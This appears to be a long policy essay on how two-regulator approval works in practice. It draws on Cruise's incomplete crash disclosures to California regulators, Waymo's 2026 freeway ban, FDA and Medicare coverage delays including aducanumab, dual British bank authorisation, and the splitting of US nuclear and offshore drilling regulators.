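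Cruise briefed the California DMV and the Highway Patrol the next day. The DMV later wrote that the video they saw at that meeting ended when the car first stopped. A Cruise employee also phoned an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and told her that the car had stopped immediately on impact and contacted remote staff, but he left out the dragging, according to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Cruise held similar briefings for the San Francisco mayor's office and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, according to Fortune (2024).

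| Date in October 2023 | DMV | CPUC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sees a video that ends at the first stop | Hears by telephone that the car stopped on impact |
| 5 | – | Asks Cruise for information, including video |
| 11 | Is trying to get a longer video | Learns this from the DMV |
| 13 | Receives the full video | – |
| 18 | – | Hears from Cruise that the full video is coming |
| 19 | – | Receives the full video |
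| 24 | Suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver lapses |

SFBay reported that the DMV found out about the missing footage from another government agency. That agency was probably not the CPUC, because its staff were still learning about the longer video from the DMV on 11 October.

The DMV then had the full video for six days while the CPUC waited for Cruise to send it. The ruling records that the two agencies met, but not that the DMV shared the video.

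The CPUC already had a rule meant to keep the two agencies equally informed. Companies that charge for driverless rides must send the CPUC every report that the DMV's rules require, at the same time as they send it to the DMV. But Cruise gave its incomplete accounts in a meeting and a telephone call, which the rule doesn't cover. The DMV also required few reports about cars in public service at the time, so the CPUC was entitled to few copies.

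### Cruise's explanation

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with the CPUC on 25 January (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers found that employees had played, or tried to play, the full video at the briefings on 3 October. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly or in full. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, employees meant to let the "video speak for itself". They never mentioned the dragging aloud, because they assumed officials would see it and ask.

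The firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed "does not establish" an intention to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. But it harshly criticized the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" and found that Cruise showed journalists an incomplete video because it was fixated on blaming the human driver.

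A bad connection could explain what happened at the DMV but not the call to the CPUC, because a telephone call can't show video. On 24 October Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video, but the CPUC had asked for that video on 5 October and waited two weeks for it.

### The penalties

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, with immediate effect and no end date (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)). One ground was the car's behaviour after the collision. Another was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which the DMV said made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. The DMV had good reason to treat this as a safety problem in itself, because its approvals depend heavily on what manufacturers certify about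 their own cars.

On 1 December a commissioner and an administrative law judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered Cruise to show why the commission should not punish it. They counted 15 days, from 3 to 18 October, on which Cruise had withheld the full account. In January Cruise asked to use the commission's mediation programme. The judge refused because Cruise was the only party and would be negotiating "against and with itself" (CPUC, 2024).

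Cruise eventually paid $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, which Claims Journal (2024) reported was the most the commission could impose. The December ruling had also cited a law that allows fines of up to $100,000 per offence, but that law is written for public utilities. Cruise held a charter carrier's permit, so the commission fined it under a scale designed for limousine firms.

The federal penalties were larger. In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million on Cruise because its crash reports left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission makes the innocent explanation harder to accept, but it concerned the federal report, so it doesn't settle what employees intended in the meetings with state officials.

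The DMV's suspension hurt Cruise more than any of these fines. The company never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the service.

### What stops when a regulator withdraws its approval

When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the CPUC's permission for driverless rides lapsed automatically, without a vote. A CPUC suspension does not automatically end a DMV permit.

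| What happens | Driverless cars on the road | Paid driverless rides | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends the driverless permits | Stop | Stop automatically | DMV, though the CPUC may then impose its own suspension |
| DMV restricts the permit, for example to exclude freeways | Continue within the new limits | Continue within the new limits | DMV |
| CPUC suspends permission to carry passengers | May continue without passengers | Stop | CPUC |
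| Company pauses voluntarily | Company decides | Company decides | Company |

If the CPUC had acted alone against Cruise, the cars could have kept driving through San Francisco without passengers. The woman under the car was not a passenger, and an empty car could have injured her just as badly. Losing fares would probably have led Cruise to run fewer cars, but that is a slow and indirect way to deal with a dangerous car. A commercial regulator that discovers a driving hazard therefore needs the technical regulator to act.

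The automatic link protects people quickly, because dangerous cars do not stay on the road while a second hearing is held. It also means the commercial regulator does not have to reconsider its own decision. Cruise's accident came less than two months after the CPUC allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco. On the day of the suspension, the city attorney, David Chiu, asked the commission to reverse that expansion. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) noted that the city had earlier asked the commission to make the companies meet safety requirements before they expanded. The commission's case against Cruise, however, was about what the company had disclosed, not whether the August approval should have carried conditions.

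### Waymo's recall and the expansion that followed

Waymo's cars had 13 incidents in freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May 2026. The company stopped its freeway rides in May but kept the cars running on other streets. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo filed a voluntary recall of 3,871 cars with NHTSA in June. Such a recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, which the company can repair with a software update. Waymo said that it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators" about the pause, but did not say which state agencies.

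Waymo began returning to freeways on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Sixteen days later, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento, San Diego and other areas. They did not mention the recall or the freeway pause in their approval letter.

The order of events partly explains the omission. The incidents that the DMV later singled out happened on 18 May, after Waymo had answered the staff's questions about disruptions. The last comment period also closed before the recall, so no objector could have raised it in time. But staff did not decide until August, so they had plenty of time to ask another question.

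Staff relied on the DMV's approval of 21 November 2025 to establish that Waymo's driving was safe. The DMV gave that approval months before any of the 13 incidents. A safety approval is evidence of what the technical regulator believed on the day it signed, and it becomes weaker evidence as the cars, the software and the record of incidents change. The CPUC could have asked the DMV to confirm briefly in writing that nothing since November had changed its view.

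The DMV might well have given that statement, because Waymo had updated its software and no one knew of a new incursion. Refusing the expansion would probably not have prevented the later incidents either, because the worst of them happened near Burlingame, on the San Francisco Peninsula, where Waymo already operated.

### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 while officers were running a traffic break, deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

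On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The DMV will review that evidence and can keep the ban if it finds the evidence inadequate, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

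The DMV's new enforcement powers let it remove the hazard it had identified without stopping the rest of the service. Some rides are longer without freeways, but Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week nationwide.

A DMV spokesperson said that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents of 18 May (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). Waymo had called its May pause voluntary. The two descriptions may refer to the same pause, and the spokesperson did not say whether the DMV had ordered any part of it. This matters because a company that pauses voluntarily can decide for itself when the problem is fixed. Waymo's cars were in a closed work zone again 99 days after they returned to the freeways.

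Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It also took its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, an overall crash rate is a poor measure of the danger to road workers, because cars seldom encounter closed lanes.

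The CPUC took no public action afterwards, and did not need to for paid freeway rides to stop. In the latest reports, from 18 November, the ban was still in force and the DMV had given no date for reviewing it.

### Did the regulators avoid blame?

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that officials usually care more about escaping blame than about earning credit. Voters react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, so an official may lose more by harming a few people than they would gain by helping many. Weaver listed tactics officials use to avoid blame, including passing the decision to somebody else and finding a scapegoat.

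Christopher Hood developed the idea in *The Blame Game* (2011), a study of how governments protect themselves from blame. He wrote that officials can argue about events after they happen or prepare in advance. In his account, they can prepare by dividing formal responsibility so that no single body holds all of it, or by following fixed procedures so that nobody appears to have used judgement.

Two-regulator approval can offer both kinds of protection. A regulator that approves a product alone has a strong reason to fear approving a dangerous one, because no other regulator shares the blame. When two regulators sign, each can blame the other, which may weaken the fear that normally makes them cautious.

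The Cruise case supports this only in part. The CPUC described itself as a victim, arguing in its ruling that Cruise had misled the DMV "and, in turn, the Commission" about the video. This focus on the company's conduct drew attention away from the August approval, much as Weaver's account would predict. But Cruise had left out the dragging, so the CPUC did not invent a scapegoat by punishing the company. CPUC staff could also have waited for the DMV if they had wanted to avoid responsibility, but they demanded the video on 5 October, three days after the accident and well before the suspension made the case a scandal.

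The theory fits Cruise better than it fits either regulator. The company was so intent on blaming the other driver that it damaged its credibility with the agencies that controlled its permits.

In Waymo's case, the CPUC's approval letter looks like an example of both of Hood's methods. Staff assigned safe driving to the DMV and described their own task as checking a plan against a list of requirements. The DMV's timing is harder to explain this way. The agency restricted Waymo within six days of the Route 101 incident, while video of the Interstate 280 encounter was spreading online, so embarrassment might have prompted the order. But the DMV did not announce the order until 17 November (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and an agency acting mainly for show would have told the public sooner.

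Both agencies also answer to the same governor, who appoints the CPUC's commissioners and the DMV's director. Voters can hold the governor responsible for both agencies, so the governor gains little when one blames the other. Blame is easier to shift when the regulators belong to different governments, as with NHTSA and the California agencies.

### When the law sends the question elsewhere

A regulator that says another body is responsible may be avoiding a decision or obeying the law. Blame avoidance theory alone isn't enough to tell which, because the approval letter would contain the same sentence either way. It helps to check whether the regulator had a legal power that it chose not to use.

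CPUC staff had few grounds for refusing Waymo's expansion. The commissioners had authorized them only to check the safety plan, so staff would have exceeded their authority if they had rejected the expansion because they distrusted Waymo's freeway driving.

Staff had the power to ask questions, as they had shown in May. Waymo's plan covers risks to passengers, and a passenger whose car enters a closed work zone is at risk. Staff could have asked what Waymo does for that passenger without having to judge the software themselves.

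The commissioners had more freedom than their staff because they wrote the 2020 requirements. They chose to focus the requirements on passenger service because the DMV already regulated driving. Their reason was sensible, since two agencies examining the same software could reach contradictory conclusions. But they could have chosen otherwise, so they are more responsible than their staff for an approval process with no step for considering a recent recall.

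The CPUC has sometimes described its role more broadly. In the Cruise ruling, it referred to its duty "to understand and ensure the safety" of driverless passenger service and complained that Cruise had misled it about whether the cars could operate safely after a collision. In Waymo's case, CPUC staff left questions of safe driving to the DMV.

The two positions are compatible if the commission needs to know about driving hazards but leaves the DMV to judge them. A commission that insists on being told about hazards should then be able to explain how it uses the information. Showing deliberate avoidance would require other evidence, such as internal messages in which staff discussed the recall and decided to leave it out. No such evidence has emerged.

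### How a second investigator can help

The Cruise case is also good evidence for having more than one regulator. The DMV learned that its video was incomplete because another agency had different information. If Cruise had briefed only the DMV, the shorter version might have gone unquestioned for much longer. The CPUC then heard about the longer video from the DMV while its own request was unanswered.

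Separate records also helped to expose the company's later claims. The CPUC had sworn statements from two of its employees about what Cruise had told them and when the video arrived, so it could check Cruise's 24 October blog post against a dated account independent of both Cruise and the DMV.

This benefit came from several agencies investigating the same accident and did not depend on two of them having approved the service. NHTSA does not license robotaxis, yet it obtained the largest penalty. A government could get much of the same protection from one licensing body and a separate accident investigator with the right to demand evidence.

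The benefit also depends on the agencies comparing what a company tells them. If each agency accepts a private briefing, the company can leave something out of either one. In October 2023, eight days passed before the DMV and the CPUC discussed the longer video, and another eight before the CPUC got it. Under the DMV's 2026 reporting rules, the CPUC should receive much more information through its copying rule, but that rule still doesn't cover what a company says in a meeting. After a serious accident, the two agencies could hold the first briefing together and require the company to give both of them the complete recording that day.

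## When the second regulator is slow or disagrees: medicine and banking

The CPUC eventually approved each Waymo expansion that the DMV had approved, so the main drawback of its review was delay. In American medicine the second decision can take years, and in one well-known case the second agency openly disagreed with the first. British banking law gives both regulators the same deadline.

### Permission to sell and willingness to pay

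A company may not sell a new drug or a new type of medical device in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is satisfied that it is safe and effective. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) then decides whether Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, will pay for it. By law, Medicare pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary" and belongs to a defined benefit category.

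A product that Medicare refuses to cover is still legal, but few patients can pay for an expensive one themselves. Private insurers often wait for Medicare's decision, but they don't always follow it. *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration to Medicare* (Sexton, Perl and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which only about half of private insurers' decisions matched Medicare's national ones, and the rest were split evenly between stricter and more generous.

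The FDA and CMS can disagree without either being wrong. The FDA asks whether a product works for its stated use, often relying on evidence from trial volunteers. CMS asks whether it helps Medicare's patients, who are mostly over 65 and often have several illnesses. A heart device tested mainly on 55-year-olds could satisfy the FDA but leave CMS unsure whether it helps Medicare's patients.

### The wait for Medicare coverage

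Sexton and colleagues began with 281 products that the FDA authorized from 2016 to 2019, nearly all through the two routes for devices with no close equivalent on the market. Medicare did not pay directly for 110 of them, such as surgical supplies. Another 107 could use existing billing codes and coverage rules. The remaining 64 needed new coverage, and the researchers tracked them until the end of 2022.

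Only 28 of the 64 had gained even nominal coverage by then. The estimated median wait was 5.7 years, compared with 266 days for Waymo's slowest expansion. (The estimate takes account of the products that were still waiting when the study ended.)

| Time since FDA authorization | All 64 products | Large companies | Companies with fewer than 200 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% covered | 18% | 6% |
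| 3 years | 25% | 36% | 17% |
| 5 years | 41% | 68% | 19% |

The 5.7-year median describes fewer than a quarter of the products in the sample. The true median could be as low as 4.4 years, and the study was too short to give an upper limit.

Strong evidence did not clearly speed up Medicare coverage, though it should have if the review were mainly catching weakly supported products. Of the 64 products, 39 had the best kind of clinical evidence when the FDA authorized them. After three years, 26% of these had coverage, against 24% of the others. After five years the figures were 49% and 28%, but the overall difference in waiting time was not statistically significant. With only 64 products, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Company size had a much clearer effect, as large companies can hire specialists in the payment system and pay for extra studies.

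CMS is responsible for only part of the delay. The American Medical Association, a doctors' organization, develops most billing codes for medical procedures, and a new code takes 12 to 15 months. The researchers also measured the delay from FDA authorization, so it includes any time a company took before it asked Medicare for coverage. But CMS also has limited capacity, and it opened only three or four national coverage reviews a year between 2018 and 2021.

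Sexton and colleagues mostly treated faster access as desirable because the FDA had already found the products safe and effective. They acknowledged that collecting more evidence on Medicare patients might justify some of the wait.

### Medical AI's two hurdles

The FDA's list of medical devices that use AI had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list* (2026). The FDA warns that the list is incomplete. The devices are concentrated in specialties that rely on images, such as radiology (AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*). None of them used generative AI or a large language model as of September, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

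Most of these products took the FDA's easier route, 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route accounted for 96% of the list when it had 1,247 entries, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Sexton and colleagues left out almost all devices cleared this way, as well as software that fits no Medicare benefit category, so their 5.7-year median does not describe medical AI.

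The second hurdle for much medical software is that Medicare has no category under which to pay for it. Hospitals usually receive no separate fee for using a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans. They may still buy it to save time, so billing records understate how much doctors use AI.

Even so, recorded use was small. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. Only two kinds of AI device appeared in more than 10,000 claims: one that assesses coronary artery disease and one that detects eye damage caused by diabetes.

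The first AI product for diabetic eye disease, now called LumineticsCore, went through the two decisions one after the other. It examines photographs of the eye and gives a result without a specialist. The FDA authorized it in April 2018, a billing code took effect in January 2021, and Medicare set a national payment rate for 2022. Even this process, which was quick by the standards of Sexton's sample, took more than three years.

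In January 2025 Medicare began paying for certain FDA-cleared mental health software when a clinician supplies it as part of treatment. In December 2025 CMS announced ACCESS, a trial payment scheme for technology-supported care of chronic conditions. The FDA announced a companion pilot in which it may allow some digital devices into the scheme before authorizing them, while their makers collect data. Medicare could then be paying for care that uses a device before the FDA has finished reviewing it, which reverses the usual order.

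### The bill to let AI prescribe drugs

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Representative David Schweikert introduced on 7 January 2025, would allow an AI system to prescribe drugs only if both the FDA and the state involved had authorized it. This follows an existing division of labour, in which the FDA regulates medical products and the states license doctors.

Schweikert's 2023 version of the bill had the same two conditions. Its wording, reproduced in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Legislative Scoring Analysis H.R. 206* (2025), called for two very different approvals. The state's permission had to come from a statute and cover "the drug involved", so a state medical board could not grant it without help from the legislature. The FDA's permission could take several forms, including 510(k) clearance or an emergency authorization.

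The 2025 bill does not specify which drugs an AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a doctor would have to review the prescription, according to the Office of Rep. David Schweikert's *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (2025). Some doctors called the bill premature. A state could settle these questions in its own law, but the bill doesn't require it to. The FDA might then assume that the state would require a doctor's review, while the state assumed that the FDA had tested the system without one.

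The bill has made no progress since January 2025, when the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still lists it there. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Even if it passed, no product based on a large language model would qualify yet, because none had the necessary FDA authorization as of September 2026.

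### Aducanumab: two agencies and the same two trials

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten months later, Medicare decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. The two agencies belong to the same federal department and reviewed largely the same evidence.

Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Its maker, Biogen, stopped both large trials of the drug in March 2019, after an early analysis predicted that they would fail. Fuller data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven advisers said no, and one was uncertain.

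The FDA approved the drug anyway through accelerated approval. This route accepts an indirect measure, here the removal of plaque, if it is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Biogen had to run another trial to confirm the benefit. The drug also had a serious side effect. Brain scans showed swelling or bleeding in about 40% of patients on the high dose, compared with about 10% on the placebo, though most of them had no symptoms.

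CMS opened its own review in July 2021 and finished it in April 2022. Its decision covered every drug of this type. Medicare would pay for a drug with accelerated approval only in randomized trials that the FDA had cleared or the National Institutes of Health supported. For a drug with full approval, it would pay for patients who joined an approved study, which could be as simple as a registry. Since most people with Alzheimer's are old enough for Medicare, the decision came close to a veto on aducanumab.

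Supporters of the restriction could point out that CMS was asking whether patients benefit, a question that accelerated approval had let the FDA postpone. Medicare cannot easily call a treatment "reasonable and necessary" without an answer. Many Medicare patients were also older and sicker than the people in Biogen's trials, so the brain swelling might be more dangerous for them.

Drug companies and patient groups objected that CMS was overruling the FDA on a scientific question. CMS had seen no major trial that the FDA had not, and the FDA has far more experience judging drugs. The objectors argued that if a payer can demand a new randomized trial, FDA approval means much less than Congress intended. The restriction also made access depend on living near a trial site and qualifying for the trial.

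The restriction looks more justified for aducanumab than for the drugs that followed it. In a large trial reported in November 2022, lecanemab, a similar drug, slowed decline by 27%. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023, but the class-wide rule kept it from nearly all Medicare patients. CMS broadened coverage in July 2023, on the day the FDA granted full approval. Patients who could have benefited waited six months, in a disease where early treatment matters. Some doctors doubt that the benefit is large enough for patients to notice, so it is unclear how much the delay harmed them.

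CMS had little independent evidence, so its contribution was a stricter standard. The FDA's advisers had already identified the weakness in the trials, and the FDA could have prevented the dispute by following their advice. But a second body can be useful even when it sees the same data, if the first accepts a kind of proof that the second does not.

Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would drop the drug and end the confirmatory trial. It said it was moving resources to other work and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness. CMS had demanded better evidence, but by restricting coverage it had also removed most of the revenue that might have persuaded Biogen to finish collecting that evidence.

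### Two British regulators on one clock

To open, a new British bank must apply for permission from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that judges financial soundness. Under the part of the law headed *Permission to carry on regulated activities*, the PRA may give permission only with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the treatment of customers. The FCA can attach conditions to its consent. For example, it could agree only if the PRA limited the circumstances in which the bank may take deposits.

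The PRA must decide within six months of receiving a complete application, or within 12 months of receiving an incomplete one. The FCA must make its own decision within the same period. A missed deadline does not legally count as approval, so the bank still can't open.

Insurers go through the same process, and the figures below include them.

| Period | New-firm cases closed | Median time | Closed within current deadlines | Closed within planned shorter deadlines |
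|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to February 2025 | 13 | 348 days | 85% | – |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | 9 | 276 days | 100% | 67% |
| March to May 2026 | 3 | 303 days | – | 67% |

The first two rows come mainly from the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026), and the last from its *Authorisations Performance Report 2026/27*. The second row's result for the shorter deadlines comes from RegAlert's copy of the regulator's *PRA Authorisations Performance Report 2025/26 Q4* (2026). With so few cases, one difficult application can change a percentage a lot. Only two of the nine cases in 2025–26 involved deposit-takers such as banks, and one of them withdrew.

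The PRA counted every case as on time, even though the median of 276 days is much longer than six months. Most of the applications must therefore have been incomplete when they arrived, which gave the regulators up to 12 months. A company that wants a quick decision has a lot to gain by submitting a complete application.

These figures don't show how much of the time each regulator took. They show no refusals in either year, but four applicants withdrew, some perhaps because they expected to be refused. The lack of refusals therefore doesn't mean that the regulators accept everyone.

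### What the duty to coordinate requires

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, in its current form, requires each regulator to consult the other before doing anything that might seriously harm the other's objectives. Where appropriate, each must also seek information and advice from the other. The duty doesn't apply where it would conflict with a regulator's own objectives or impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit.

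The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) must publish a memorandum explaining how they will coordinate, and review it every year. They adopted the current version on 18 April 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and BoE publish updated MoU* (2024). The *Memorandum of Understanding* puts the PRA in charge of a single administrative process for firms that both regulate. The PRA sends the FCA copies of the application and supporting documents, so the applicant does not have to start again with the FCA.

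After a firm opens, the two regulators normally supervise it separately. The PRA routinely tells the FCA how much capital each firm must hold and how close it thinks the firm is to serious trouble. The FCA passes on findings about misconduct that could affect a firm's soundness. If their rules might conflict, staff refer the dispute to the head of the FCA and a deputy governor of the Bank.

The Treasury can also settle which regulator is responsible for a matter, normally with Parliament's prior approval. Such a procedure could have helped California's agencies when San Diego's transit agency complained about blocked trolley tracks. It would not help much in a dispute like the one over aducanumab, where both agencies were acting within their remits.

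### Shortening the wait without removing a decision

The British government plans to cut the deadline for deciding new firms' applications from six months to four, and from 12 months to ten if the application is incomplete. HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy Regulatory Environment* (2026) reports that 97% of those who answered the question supported shorter deadlines. The one objector feared that regulators would put speed before thoroughness. The bill needed to make the change was still before the House of Commons on 27 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), so the old deadlines still apply.

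A deadline can only shorten the part of the process it covers. CMS finished its review of aducanumab about nine months after opening it, which is close to the British median. Most products in Sexton's sample waited far longer, and few got a national review. Starting Medicare's deadline on the day of FDA authorization would probably save more time than shortening the limit on reviews already under way.

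Starting both reviews together can save even more time. The FDA and CMS have done this since 2011 through a voluntary programme called Parallel Review. Its first success was Cologuard, a home test for colon cancer. On 11 August 2014, the FDA approved the test and CMS proposed to cover it. CMS made the coverage final 59 days later. Each agency applied its own standard and could have refused.

Under parallel review, the second body sometimes reviews a product that the first then refuses. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the first body would refuse 140, so the second body's reviews of those would be wasted. That waste seems small compared with saving months on the other 860. Parallel review may also keep the second body from reviewing a product less carefully because the first has already approved it.

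But few companies have used the programme. Sexton and colleagues found that only two of the 64 products had gone through either Parallel Review or coverage with evidence development, in which Medicare pays while researchers collect more data. A company might avoid a national review because a refusal would bind Medicare everywhere, while regional contractors might be more generous. CMS created another route in 2024 for some of the most innovative devices and aims to decide on coverage within six months of FDA authorization. It expects to accept up to five devices a year, but Sexton's sample had 16 new products a year that needed coverage.

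A government can also remove the second decision, at least for a while. In January 2021 CMS published a rule that would have given "breakthrough" devices automatic Medicare coverage for up to four years after FDA authorization. During that time, no second check would have protected Medicare patients from a mistake by the FDA. CMS repealed the rule before it took effect because it was concerned about the lack of evidence on Medicare patients and about unexpected risks to them, according to *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices*.

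Limited permission is a compromise between waiting and automatic approval. The British bill would create provisional licences that let new firms start on "a temporary and limited basis" while they apply for full authorization, a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 contributions to the Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] 2026-27*. The Treasury designed the licences for young firms that need only the FCA's approval, so new banks would still have to wait for both regulators. Such a licence gives a firm some income and the regulator a record to judge. Aducanumab's restricted coverage had a similar purpose, but it gave Biogen so little income that the company stopped before the evidence arrived.

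## Why governments split regulators, and why some merge them again

Governments usually split a regulator to stop it from going easy on an industry it also promotes. The United States split its nuclear and offshore drilling regulators after each lost public trust. When governments merge regulators, they usually want one body to be responsible for the whole result. Britain merged its two rail regulators and plans to merge the regulators of English water.

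### The case for splitting

Economists say an industry has captured its regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. An agency that promotes an industry, or collects money from it, looks successful when the industry grows, so a safety problem becomes an obstacle to the agency's goals. Its officials may give companies the benefit of the doubt without noticing. State bank examiners, for example, seem to have been lenient mainly because they worried about the local economy. An agency whose only job is safety has less to lose by refusing approval.

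Splitting a regulator also makes it harder for companies to influence approvals. A company that needs two approvals has to win over two sets of officials with different careers, budgets and political overseers, and the product is still blocked if either set stays honest.

But a second veto also helps companies that want to keep competitors out, because they have to persuade only one of the two bodies to refuse. A taxi company that wanted to block robotaxis, for example, would have a second regulator to lobby.

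### A model of two regulators and one firm

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and Martimort used a mathematical model to show when splitting regulators makes capture harder. In models of this kind, a government pays a firm to provide a service but does not know the firm's true costs. A firm that can hide its low costs keeps the excess payment as profit. Regulators may find evidence of the true costs, which they can report or conceal in return for a bribe. To keep them honest, the government must make reporting worth at least as much to them as silence.

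A simplified example with invented figures shows why it helps to divide the evidence. Suppose there are two pieces of evidence, and the firm makes a hidden profit of $14 million if neither comes out, $4 million if one does, and nothing if both do.

A single regulator who holds both pieces of evidence can charge the firm up to $14 million for silence, so the government has to offer a reward of that size for reporting them. Suppose instead that two regulators hold one piece each, and neither knows what the other has found. The first regulator's silence is worth only $4 million to the firm if the other reports her evidence, and $10 million ($14 million minus $4 million) if the other has found nothing. A regulator who wants to be sure the firm will accept can therefore ask for no more than $4 million. The government can keep both honest with rewards of $4 million each, or $8 million in total.

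The result holds only if regulators make safe offers of this kind, as Laffont and Martimort acknowledge. A regulator willing to gamble could ask for $10 million and hope that the other had found nothing. The two must also hold different information and not collude with each other. If both rely on the same company report, each knows what the other knows, and most of the protection disappears.

Splitting a regulator can make outcomes less efficient even when everyone is honest. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) models two regulators who deal with the same firm in turn. Compared with a single regulator, they leave the firm with less hidden profit but make the outcome less efficient. In such models, this usually happens because each regulator restricts the firm's output to reduce its profit and ignores the effect on the other's goals, so customers get too little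 of the service.

The regulators could coordinate to avoid this, but coordination weakens the protection against bribery. If they shared all their evidence before either reported it, a company could bribe them together to stay silent, as it could a single regulator. The Cruise case suggests that sharing is usually worth the risk, because the company's incomplete accounts were a more immediate problem than bribery. The model is also about hidden costs, and nobody has shown that its results apply to safety, where officials may be lenient because they believe the company.

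### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and protecting the public from it. By the early 1970s, critics thought the AEC was putting the industry's growth ahead of public safety. The main dispute was over emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor from melting if it loses its normal coolant. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts doubted that its standards for these systems were strict enough, and critics accused the agency of suppressing such doubts.

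Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development. A company still needed only one federal safety licence, so the split did not create a second approval.

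The change was also smaller than it looked, because the AEC had already separated its regulatory staff from its development staff in 1961, and the regulatory staff largely became the NRC. That staff had judged Bodega Head unsuitable for a reactor in 1964, while still part of an agency that promoted nuclear power.

Later reviews found that independence had not solved the problem. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. It also thought the agency was too preoccupied with licensing plants to give safety enough attention. In 1987 a congressional subcommittee published a report titled *NRC Coziness with Industry*.

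In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did this in large part to spare the owner expense, but the agency disputed that. By then, the NRC had gone 27 years without a formal duty to promote nuclear power.

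### The offshore drilling regulator

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue and regulated drilling safety. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

By the end of 2011, three bodies had replaced the old agency:

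- The Office of Natural Resources Revenue collects the money.
- The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) awarded leases and reviewed environmental effects.
- The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) regulated safety.

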